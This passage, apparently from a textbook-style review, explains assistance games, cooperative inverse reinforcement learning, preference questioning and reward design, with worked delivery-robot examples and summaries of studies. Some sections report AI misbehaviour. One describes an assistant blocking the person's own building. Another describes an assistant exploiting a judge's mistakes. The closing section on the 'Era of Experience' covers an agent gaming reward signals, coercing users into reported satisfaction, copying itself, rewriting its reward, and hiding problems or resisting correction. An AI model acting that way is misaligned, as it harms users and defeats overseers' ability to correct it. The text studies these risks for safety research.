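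## Assistance games, in which the agent learns the reward while helping

Most of the methods so far turn evidence about a person into a reward function, and an agent then maximises that function, including its errors. In an *assistance game*, the agent and the person both try to maximise the person's reward, but the agent is never given a finished reward function and has to learn the reward from what the person does.

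*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined the game for two players, a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, R(s, h, a; θ), which depends on the state *s*, the person's action *h*, the robot's action *a* and a parameter θ. At the start, θ is drawn at random from a distribution that both players know, but only the person sees its value. At each step, both players see the state, choose an action and then see what the other did. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximises the expected return. The robot's policy can depend on the states and actions it has seen, but not on the rewards, which it doesn't observe.

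The robot tries to increase the person's reward without copying the person's desires. If someone wants coffee every morning, the robot should bring them coffee rather than start wanting coffee for itself.

### Learning during the task instead of before it

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the evidence stops before the robot starts work, its best policy is to maximise the reward for the average θ in its final belief. Suppose the delivery robot thinks there is a 50% chance that its user minds about the flower bed. The shortcut is worth 9 if the user doesn't mind and 6 if they do, an average of 7.5, and the long way is worth 8. A robot that has finished learning therefore takes the long way every time, for a total of 80 over ten trips.

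In an assistance game, the robot can take the shortcut once and see whether the user objects. The first trip is worth 7.5 on average. After that the robot can choose the better route, so the other nine trips are worth an average of 8.5 each, for an expected total of 84. Finding out what the user wants increases the reward they share, so the robot doesn't need a separate bonus for exploring. The gain depends on the user being there and objecting when they mind.

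Planning in this way is difficult because the robot has to consider how each action might change its beliefs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the two-player game reduces to a single-agent planning problem in which the robot needs to track only the current state and its belief about θ. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) exponentially reduces the computation needed and removes the requirement that the person act perfectly rationally.

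### Why the person should teach

The person also has a reason to change their behaviour. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) explains that acting in ways that inform the robot about the reward makes it more helpful later. This can be worth a small immediate loss.

In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ to the person and each staple 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. When θ is 0.49, the person slightly prefers staples.

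| The person makes | Worth | The robot then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

Someone working alone would make two staples. But a robot that sees two staples learns only that θ is below 0.5, so it estimates 0.25 and makes only staples. By giving up 0.02, the person gains 4.1 from the robot's work. The same reasoning applies whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55.

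Standard inverse reinforcement learning is based on the assumption that people demonstrate a task as they would do it alone. The example shows that such demonstrations are not always the best way to teach a robot, even one designed around this assumption. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues confirmed this in a simulated navigation task with 500 random reward functions, in which the robot inferred the reward by the maximum-entropy method of Ziebart and colleagues. A simulated expert typically went straight to the most rewarding place and stayed there, while a simulated teacher also visited other rewarding places. The robot had lower regret after watching the teacher, although the teacher's behaviour did not match the robot's model of how people act.

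Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore expect experienced users to depart from expert behaviour. Their optimal solutions also assume that the two players can agree on strategies before the game starts, which they acknowledge is unrealistic for people.

### Reading an action as a message

If people choose their actions to teach a robot, it can learn more by inferring why they chose one action over another that would have served them equally well. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) studies this in a game where a person and a robot build one of two shapes. Two blocks are already stacked. The tall shape needs one more block on top and one at the side, while the wide shape needs two more at the side. The person places one block, then the robot places the last. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1.

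Suppose the robot starts with a 20% belief in the wide shape, and the person puts a block at the side. A *literal* robot assumes that the person ignores it. Someone who wants the wide shape would always make this move, and someone who wants the tall one would make it half the time, so the robot's belief in the wide shape rises to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3.

The robot still assigns the tall shape a higher probability and puts its block on top. The person could not have prevented this, since starting with a block on top would have been even stronger evidence for the tall shape. The same thing happens whenever the robot initially assigns the wide shape a probability below 1/3, no matter how rational it assumes the person is.

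A *pragmatic* robot models a person who expects to work with the literal robot. If that person wants the tall shape, they should put their block on top, which leaves no doubt about their goal. A block at the side would leave some doubt, and the literal robot sometimes makes mistakes when it is unsure. With β = 1 for the literal robot's choices, the person's expected reward is 1.76 from the top and 1.32 from the side. Only someone who wants the wide shape should therefore start at the side, so the pragmatic robot responds to a block there by completing the wide shape.

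Lazarski and Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning solves the whole game under two conditions. No two goals can share a best teaching action, and these actions must yield as much reward as the pair could achieve if both knew the goal. Their algorithm checks these conditions in time proportional to the number of goals and of each player's actions. The office-supplies game fails the check because teaching lowers the person's reward by 0.02.

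They tested the method by calculating the robot's belief in the two-shape game for a range of starting beliefs and levels of human rationality. The literal robot's belief levelled off at the predicted ceiling, while the pragmatic robot's approached certainty as the person became more rational. No people took part, so the test could not show whether real users would reason in this way. The answer matters a great deal for how often the robot builds the right shape. With a 20% chance that the person wants the wide shape, the success rates are:

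| | Person ignores the robot | Person teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 80% | 80% |
| Pragmatic robot | 60% | 100% |

The pragmatic robot does worse with a person who ignores it because someone who wants the tall shape will start at the side half the time, and the robot will take this as a request for the wide one. In this example, the pragmatic robot has the advantage only if more than half of users teach. Lazarski and Fisac acknowledge that such robots may be sensitive to wrong assumptions about the user. They reply that a pragmatic robot at least responds more to what the person does, so the person has more control over the outcome. This helps a user who has learned the convention, but a newcomer may not know it exists.

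### When there are too few signals

Better inference cannot help if the person has too few ways to express what they want. Suppose the person wants a parcel left at the door, in the shed or with a neighbour, each with probability 1/3. The robot's remote control has only two buttons. The reward is 1 if the robot picks the right place and 0 otherwise.

The robot can link each button to one place, so at least one of the three places is never its response. Whatever the user does, the pair therefore succeeds at most two thirds of the time. One way to reach this limit is to use the first button for the door and the second for both the shed and the neighbour. When the user presses the second button, a robot that reasons perfectly knows that the two places are equally likely and still has to guess, so the success rate is

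1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3.

Choosing at random doesn't help either, because a random strategy is a mixture of fixed ones, and no fixed strategy does better than two thirds. A third button would remove the limit, and so would letting the user press twice before the robot sets out.

Here the robot knows exactly how the user chooses a button, so a wrong model of the user does not cause the loss. If what the user wants changes at random from one delivery to the next, watching them for longer would not help either.

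### How well a pair can learn to cooperate

In the button example, the user and the robot must still agree on what each button means. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how a pair can learn these meanings over many rounds. In each round, the person sees what they currently want and acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. Unlike the robot in the original game, this assistant sees the reward after each round.

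The benchmark is the best fixed pair of strategies in hindsight. Even a modest game with 10 wants, 5 human actions and 10 responses has 5¹⁰ × 10⁵ pairs, or nearly a trillion, which is far too many to try one by one. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient algorithms for both players whose average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the benchmark.

The case where the person's action serves only as a signal shows where this fraction comes from. With *k* signals, the assistant can use at most *k* different responses, and the goal is to choose responses that together satisfy as many wants as possible. A simple method picks the response that satisfies the most wants, then repeatedly picks the one that satisfies the most remaining wants. At each step, adding the best possible set of *k* responses would close the whole gap between the current total and the best total, so at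 least one response in that set closes at least 1/*k* of the gap. Each pick therefore leaves at most 1 − 1/*k* of the gap. After *k* picks, the gap is at most (1 − 1/*k*)ᵏ of the best total, which is less than 1/e, or about 37%.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use a more elaborate method that also works when the person's actions have value in themselves. It relies on the same diminishing returns. The more wants the available responses already satisfy, the less another response can add.

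They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better fraction unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for a large class of problems that computer scientists widely believe have none. The proof builds on a 1998 result by Feige that approximating the best choice of *k* responses any more closely is equally hard.

The limit applies to the hardest games, so assistants may lose less than 37% of the reward in practice. The button example has only 72 pairs of fixed strategies, so a computer can check them all and find one that succeeds two thirds of the time. The general guarantee is only 63% of that, a success rate of 42%.

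Learning can also be slow. Without prior coordination, the average shortfall from the guaranteed level shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/4) over *T* rounds, so halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree beforehand on a code for announcing changes of strategy, halving it takes only four times as many.

The person's part of the algorithm is hard to imagine in everyday use, because in each round they would have to calculate a good joint plan from everything they had wanted before, then carry out their half of it. The assistant needs to know less about the game, but it needs an accurate reward after each round, which the earlier sections showed is difficult to obtain.

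The guarantee also requires that the sequence of wants be fixed before play begins. If wants could depend on the players' earlier actions, an adversary could hold the pair in the button example to an average of 1/2 while the best fixed pair achieved at least 2/3. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an assistant whose behaviour changes what the person wants, such as the one that turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

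### A large assistance game in Minecraft

Earlier experiments with assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. An algorithm whose running time grows with the number of goals would be useless in that game, even if it were efficient in theory.

The task is to build a house in the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions. Only the person can see the blueprint. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 and each incorrect one loses 1, whoever makes it. The assistant can help with some jobs, such as digging foundations, when it knows very little about the design, but it needs specific information to help with decorations.

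An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues think the reward was too noisy, because it depended partly on the person's actions and because even a sensible guess about the house was sometimes wrong. Rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself helped a little, but they warn that this could be dangerous, since the assistant could earn more reward by stopping the person from building and placing the blocks itself.

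The AssistanceZero algorithm separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. One part of a neural network estimates which type of block belongs at each position, and another predicts the person's next action. The assistant uses these predictions to simulate possible sequences of actions and picks a promising one. The method extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go at a superhuman level.

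Training also needed a simulated person. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models with recordings of five people building houses. Two models that assumed people choose nearly optimal actions predicted their behaviour badly. These models finished about 96% of a house in five minutes, compared with 42% for real people. Assistants trained with them performed worst, which is direct evidence that this convenient assumption can make an assistant less useful. The best assistants came from models that combined imitation of the recordings with some planning.

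The table compares AssistanceZero with two assistants based on imitation, all working with the same simulated person.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts what the person would do next | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also trained to imitate a human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

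In one study, 16 participants each built a house once for practice and then four more times, in random order: alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. For example, after someone removed one or two wrong blocks, it removed others like them.

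The study shows that the approach can work with real people in a fairly complex task, but not that it beats RLHF. The comparison included only the imitation stage that usually comes before RLHF, because Laidlaw and colleagues found full RLHF hard to apply to this task. For example, a judge cannot easily tell whether a step left was more useful than a step up.

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove the incentive for deception, since the assistant's return depends on the true reward rather than the person's approval. This is clearly right in Minecraft, because the program compares every block with the blueprint. For chatbots, they propose training on written descriptions of tasks, with one language model playing the user and another judging whether the assistant completed the task. An assistant that fooled the simulated user would still get a low reward. But the judge's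 verdict would be the reward, so the assistant could gain by exploiting the judge's mistakes or any difference between the written task and what a real user wants.

### People who do not know their own reward

The participants in Minecraft had a blueprint, but people have no equivalent for most of what they want. Armstrong objects that assistance games assume the person knows their true reward function. He argues that people instead have a collection of partial preferences that make sense mainly in familiar situations. Any complete reward function would have to be constructed from these preferences.

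He accepts that the assumption is harmless in many applications, but it becomes dangerous when an assistant relies on it too heavily. Suppose someone says that money is what they really want, and confirms it when asked. An assistant that assumes people know their own reward has no reason to ask more, and will pursue money at the expense of everything else. If it treated the answer as a simplification, it would ask about unusual cases, such as having plenty of money but nothing to spend it on.

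A designer could answer part of this objection by changing the human model. If the model allows that people may answer confidently without considering unusual cases, "yes, I'm sure" becomes weaker evidence about θ, and the assistant has a reason to keep asking. But the game still assumes that θ exists.

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops the assumption that the person knows the reward at the start. In its model, the person requests one of several options, the robot picks the same or a different one, and the person then experiences the reward. The robot sees only the requests.

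Suppose the long way is always worth 8 to the delivery user, while the shortcut is worth 10 on dry days and 5 on muddy ones. Four days in five are dry, so the shortcut is worth 9 on average. If the user first tries the shortcut on a muddy day, they will ask for the long way from then on. A robot that assumes they know what they like will comply, and the user will never discover that the shortcut is better on average. Chan and colleagues prove that this kind of robot can keep a learner on an inferior choice forever.

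A robot that models the user as still learning can take the shortcut occasionally, and less often over time, to see whether the user's requests change. Chan and colleagues prove that such a robot eventually chooses the best option almost all the time, as long as the person most often requests whichever option has been best on average so far.

A person who learns badly alone can be easy to help. Suppose every result is either good or bad, and the person repeats a request after a good result and switches after a bad one. Alone, they would keep abandoning the best option whenever it gave a bad result. But a robot helping them can infer from each request whether the last result was good, so it can learn as well as if it had seen the rewards.

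Chan later wrote in *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper* that the setting of this work may be too simple to be interesting and that real human data would have made the paper stronger. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* explains that the problem is hard to solve because the robot needs beliefs about the person's beliefs about the reward. Chan also thinks that assistance games in general saw little use because they were too hard to apply to large models and complicated settings. AssistanceZero, which appeared before he wrote this, is some evidence that assistance games can work in complicated settings, though only for people who can see their goal.

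The model only partly addresses Armstrong's point. It assumes every option has a fixed average reward for the person to discover, so it covers someone who has never tasted durian and doesn't know whether they would like it, but not someone whose preferences are too incomplete to settle the question.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trains an assistant to increase the person's *empowerment*, roughly how much their actions can influence what happens later, instead of modelling their reward. A delivery robot trained this way might unlock a gate so that the user could take either route, without needing to know which they prefer. This is useful when the user will make the final choice, but less so when they want the robot to choose for them, because empowerment counts the outcomes a person could bring about, whether or not they would want them.

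## Building the reward model together in practice

Working systems rarely solve a full assistance game. Instead, they use simpler methods in which the agent asks questions, designers change how people give feedback, or someone revises a reward function after seeing the behaviour it produces.

### What a question is worth

Suppose the delivery user keeps choosing the long way, and the robot can't tell why. They may dislike having the flower bed trampled, which makes the shortcut worth 5 to them. Or they may wrongly believe that the shortcut loses parcels, in which case it is really worth 9. If the two explanations are equally likely, the shortcut is worth 7 on average, so the robot takes the long way, which is worth 8.

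A truthful answer would let the robot take the long way for a user who cares about the flowers and the shortcut for one who doesn't. The expected return would then rise to (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, so the question is worth asking if answering it lowers the user's reward by less than 0.5. If the answer holds for ten trips, it is worth up to 5.

The value of a truthful answer also depends on what the robot already believes. Let *q* be the probability it assigns to the user only misjudging the risk. The answer is worth *q* when *q* is at most 3/4, and 3(1 − *q*) above that. This value peaks at 0.75 when *q* = 3/4, where the two routes have the same expected return.

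Asking is worth much less when the user's answers are unreliable. If the user answers correctly 80% of the time, "I don't mind about the flowers" raises the shortcut's expected value only to 8.2, and the value of asking falls from 0.5 to 0.1. At 75% accuracy, the value of asking falls to zero.

The wording of the question matters too. "Do you mind if I cross the flowers?" would distinguish the two kinds of user, but "Which route do you prefer?" would not, because both think the shortcut is worth 5 and would give the same answer.

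### Asking about what the teaching missed

Robotics researchers often choose questions by *information gain*, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the reward. In the delivery example, the question about flowers gains one bit and the question about routes gains nothing. But information gain doesn't measure whether the answer will change what the robot does. If the shortcut were worth either 5 or 7, the question about flowers would still gain one bit, but the robot would take the long way whatever the user said.

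People teaching a robot tend to focus on some features of the task and neglect others. Someone guiding a robot arm that carries coffee might keep it well away from a laptop but give little thought to how close it passes to a person. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) points out that the robot can form a wrong belief about the neglected feature and then waste its first questions on correcting it.

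The method first uses the demonstrations and a language model to sort the features into three groups: well-taught, neglected, and irrelevant. It keeps what the robot learned about the well-taught features, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and assumes the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. The robot then shows the person pairs of movements, chosen for information gain, and the person picks the better one in each pair. Most of the remaining uncertainty concerns the neglected features, so the questions focus on them. The robot can also tell the person which feature to look at.

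Merker and colleagues simulated two tasks and measured the true reward of the movements that the learned reward ranked highest. The true reward was 13.0% higher than with the standard method after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gain, 30.8%, came after four questions in a task with two neglected features.

In one study, 12 participants each answered ten questions in each of two tasks under four conditions. Correcting the robot's starting belief and explaining what to look at each improved the learned reward significantly, and each helped more when combined with the other. Participants found the questions easier with an explanation, but they did not significantly prefer those conditions. The experimenters gave the robot a correct list of neglected features and told participants what the arm should do, such as keep the mug upright and stay away from the laptop. The study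 therefore measured how well participants conveyed a goal they had been given, and real preferences may be harder to convey.

Explanations can also keep the robot from learning how the user weighs one feature against another. In the simulations with one neglected feature, the benefit of explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined. A user who considers only the flowers can show that they dislike trampling, but not whether they would accept an extra step to avoid it. One participant similarly complained of not knowing how much priority to give the named feature. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the instruction as the robot learns, but leave this to future work.

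The comparisons were physically much easier than guiding the arm by hand. On a standard workload questionnaire, participants rated physical demand at 3.8, while a separate group that had given demonstrations rated it at 31.7. Overall workload was not significantly lower, so the mental effort of teaching may be about the same.

### Questions from language models

A language model can ask about a preference without a prepared list of features. In Generative Active Task Elicitation, Li and colleagues let a model work out what a user wants through free-form conversation. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model that learned to ask about films. The model asked first about broad topics such as genre and decade, then about directors and visual style, and finally about details such as special effects and humour.

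Good questions can make people less careful about the answer that follows. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing earbuds or getting a smart lock installed. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. Each person then received three recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement. For instance, a recommendation for the lock might have someone else install it, as the user wanted, but miss the one-week deadline.

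People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking the recommendations, asked for fewer changes and more often accepted recommendations unchanged, including faulty ones. They were especially likely to accept a mistake in a part of the decision that a question had covered. Their general trust in the assistant did not change, so a survey about trust would not have detected the problem.

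The experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a more personal recommendation, because the answers shaped the recommendations. Either cause has the same consequence for a developer. Suppose one in five of the delivery robot's plans contains an unrelated mistake that reduces the reward by 5 unless the user catches it. If answering a question makes the user 50 percentage points less likely to catch it, the expected loss is 0.2 × 5 × 0.5 = 0.5, which cancels the gain from asking. A system that learned from which plans users accept would also record approval of plans they had barely read.

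### Teaching people to answer as the learner expects

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to get people to conform to the human model, whereas earlier sections described attempts to fit the model to people. They used the delivery-van game from the earlier comparison of summed reward and regret.

The researchers tried three changes. The first displayed each clip's summed reward or regret next to it. This requires knowing the reward already, so it only tests how far people can be influenced. The second trained people to calculate one of the two quantities, with worked examples and practice. The third changed only the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" The researchers asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" to encourage judgement by summed reward, and which path "reflects better decision-making"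 to encourage judgement by regret.

The table gives the share of answers that matched the intended rule. The last column shows whether a reward learned from those answers led to near-optimal driving more often than one learned from the control group's answers.

| Change | Intended rule | Control group | With the change | Better learned reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity on display | Summed reward | 48.6% | 75.3% | Yes |
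| Quantity on display | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | Yes |
| Training, same game | Summed reward | 53.7% | 75.5% | No |
| Training, same game | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Summed reward | 60.0% | 86.3% | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | Yes |
| New question | Summed reward | 54.8% | 65.2% | Yes |
| New question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | Yes |

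Training had a large effect on how often people judged by summed reward. It had a smaller effect on how often they judged by regret, which untrained people already did most of the time. In the new game, people trained on regret found it harder to stay focused, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret had tired them.

Getting more answers that fit the model did not always produce a better reward. Training people on summed reward in the same game raised agreement by 22 percentage points, but the learned reward did worse than the control group's, although the researchers write in their conclusion that all the training improved the learned rewards. They attribute the failure to a limit of summed reward. Adding a constant to every step changes the sums of two equally long clips by the same amount, so comparing those clips can't reveal the constant. In a game that ends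 at a destination, that constant can decide whether the van should finish or keep driving.

In two other cases the learned reward improved even though people followed the rule no more often than before. Except in the experiment that showed people the quantity, each group had only nine or ten people, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The results describe people who understood the game well, since the researchers removed 19 of 49 participants from the training experiment and 33 of 60 from the question experiment.

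#### Does training transmit the reward or change it?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues aim to change how people express their reward without changing the reward itself. In the earlier example, a delivery user who judged clips by regret led the learner to infer that setting out was worth 8 more than staying home. If the user learns to judge only what happens inside the clip, they will usually switch to staying home, and the learner will correctly infer that setting out is worth 1 less, which brings the learned reward closer to what the user wants.

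This works because the user applies the new rule to their own reward. In the experiments, the researchers supplied the reward and taught it to every participant, so they could not test whether training might make participants overlook something they personally cared about. For example, a user who had learned to compare routes by a "score so far" made up of steps and arrivals would leave the flowers out of the comparison.

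The training told participants that the better path was always the one with the higher score under the rule they were learning. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), people who had learned the summed-reward rule rated their agreement with this at 4.2, compared with 6.3 for the regret rule. The summed-reward group often gave answers they did not fully endorse, and a developer who read those answers as plain preferences would be misled.

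Training therefore seems safest when it covers only how people should combine their own evaluations, not what they should evaluate. Rewording the question meets that condition, but its effects are hard to predict. In a version of the game with random tunnels, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked people which path they would prefer "to start with", hoping to make them focus on where the van ended up. The only significant shift was towards regret, which was not the rule the researchers had intended.

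### Reward functions written by experts

Many engineers skip the feedback and write the reward by hand. They train an agent, watch what it does, adjust the reward and try again. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that all eight research groups that described their process had worked this way. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues found that 92% of the 24 practitioners they surveyed did the same, and then watched 30 experts design rewards this way.

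The task takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. The experts had about an hour to choose a reward for each combination of hungry and thirsty, along with a learning algorithm and its settings.

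Even in this simple world, 16 of the 30 submitted rewards had a best policy that differed from the best policy for the score in at least one layout. Of the 30 rewards, 25 worked when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 worked when they were in opposite corners.

Booth and colleagues trace many of these errors to a habit of 83% of the experts, who rated how good each situation was without considering how the rewards would add up. One expert gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. Each reward looks sensible alone, but together they can favour an agent that never eats. If food and water are nine steps apart, an agent that goes back and forth typically spends about ten steps eating, nine walking to the water hungry and thirsty, and nine walking back hungry. It earns 10 − 9 + 2.7 = 3.7 over 28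 steps, or about 0.13 per step. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns 0.3 per step.

These experts made the same assumption as Knox and Stone's trainers, who pressed buttons to judge an action's long-term merit. A written reward may therefore require a human model just as much as a rating does.

Trial and error also produced rewards that suited one algorithm and failed with others. Of 22 experts who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One expert tried a reward that scored 138,092 over training with one of these algorithms, then submitted another that scored 1,031. In a computer experiment with 5,196 reward functions, changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 changed their ranking almost completely (a rank correlation of 0.07).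 An engineer who keeps whichever reward trains best may therefore be choosing one that reflects the algorithm more than the task.

### Revising a written reward

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) allows for such errors by treating the written reward as evidence of what the user wants, as reward-rational choice does. The agent then acts cautiously in new environments. If an engineer tested the delivery robot only on paved paths, the absence of flower beds from the reward is not evidence that the user doesn't care about them. Booth and colleagues' results support this reading, since 11 of the 30 experts' rewards worked in the easier layouts but not in the harder ones.

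Software can also help the engineer find situations where a reward fails. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), the software proposes test environments, and the designer revises the reward after each one. With simulated designers, this method recovered a good reward faster than choosing environments at random or because they looked difficult. One of the most useful environments was a nearly empty road with two other vehicles, where the self-driving car crashed. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) measures how well a reward function's ranking of behaviours agrees with a person's, though the result is only as reliable as the preferences the person states.

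Language models now write many of the candidate rewards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes the usual loop. A model reads a description of the task and often the simulator's code, then writes several reward functions as short programs. The system trains an agent on each, evaluates the results and gives the model feedback for the next round. In one run of a method called Eureka, the model wrote eight rewards for a robot arm that had to press a button. The agents trained on them had success rates ranging from 0% to 89%.

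The researchers compared six such methods and tested 30 design variations. Only four clearly helped, including summarising the feedback and keeping the best version of each agent instead of the last. Combining a few simple choices produced two new methods that ranked above all six.

Agents with high scores did not always behave well. On a set of tasks for a humanoid robot, nine of 67 trained agents earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward for walking or crawling, and two human raters judged all nine unnatural. In another task, a robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch at one point pressed on the arm with a force of more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. With only two raters, both from the research team, the study can't show how common such failures are, but these examples are clear enough without a larger panel.

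Each of the six methods used a benchmark score or a model that looked at images to select rewards, with no person in the loop, so the comparison doesn't measure how much human correction would add. Other systems do allow human correction. In Text2Reward, for example, a person can comment on an agent's behaviour and the model rewrites the reward. The benchmark researchers found their own inspection useful because it exposed wrong task descriptions and camera angles that hid the outcome. An automatic judge given the same images and descriptions could easily have missed both.

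A designer might also write some parts of the reward and learn the rest. In *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) recommend combining fixed rewards for core moral values with a model of each user's preferences, though the paper reports no experiments. The delivery robot could have a fixed penalty for endangering anyone and learn how much its user cares about flowers. People could then inspect the fixed part, but the designer would still have to decide how much the penalty weighs against everything the robot learns.

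### A reward that adapts to satisfaction

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton propose that the reward should keep changing while the agent works. They expect future agents to learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions, with rewards drawn from measurable signals such as exam results, costs and heart rate. A neural network would select and combine these signals to suit the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", it might use heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken.

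The user would also report how satisfied they are. The agent would learn to maximise the current combination of signals, while the network would more slowly change the combination to increase the user's satisfaction. A small amount of human feedback could then guide a large amount of independent learning. For instance, if the delivery robot's user complained about the garden, the network could start to count damaged flowers, even if no engineer had thought of them.

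In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes argues that the plan would fail for very capable agents. He first objects that an agent can increase each signal without doing what the user wants. It could attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise. Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward gives the agent a reason to manipulate or coerce the user into reporting satisfaction.

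Adjusting how reward signals are combined does not help if every available combination is dangerous. Byrnes imagines a network that sets the weights on 100 signals and compares the possible settings to a "100-dimensional snake pit". He also doubts that a good reward would be enough. An agent judges its plans by the values it has learned, and the reward corrects those values only after the agent has acted. If the agent plans to copy itself to another computer or rewrite its own reward, the correction comes too late.

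Silver and Sutton expect that if a combination is bad, the user will notice and the system will adapt. Silver said in an interview that if a system distressed people by making too many paperclips, it would switch to a different combination, but that making this safe needs much more research. Byrnes agrees that changing the reward and retraining works well for today's agents and will keep working for some time. They disagree about an agent that can foresee the correction. Such an agent would do better under its current reward by hiding the problem or preventing the change, just as it would plan around any other obstacle.

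Byrnes's examples make a good case that no simple mixture of these signals is safe for an agent with that much power and foresight. They don't show that every combination is unsafe, and neither side offers an experiment. For weaker agents, the proposal should correct errors that users can see and dislike, but it offers little protection against errors they can't see or against an agent that makes users easier to please. Companies that trained chatbots on user reactions have already had trouble with such signals.

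Silver and Sutton note that one could regard human feedback as the agent's overall objective. But in an assistance game, feedback is only evidence about the reward, so the agent learns nothing about the reward from a compliment it has forced out of the user, provided that its model of the user accounts for the coercion.

Byrnes also considers limiting the agent to short-term goals, such as improving the user's fitness over the next hour. This would reduce its incentive to seize control or deceive the user, but the agent could no longer plan the months of training the user wanted help with.
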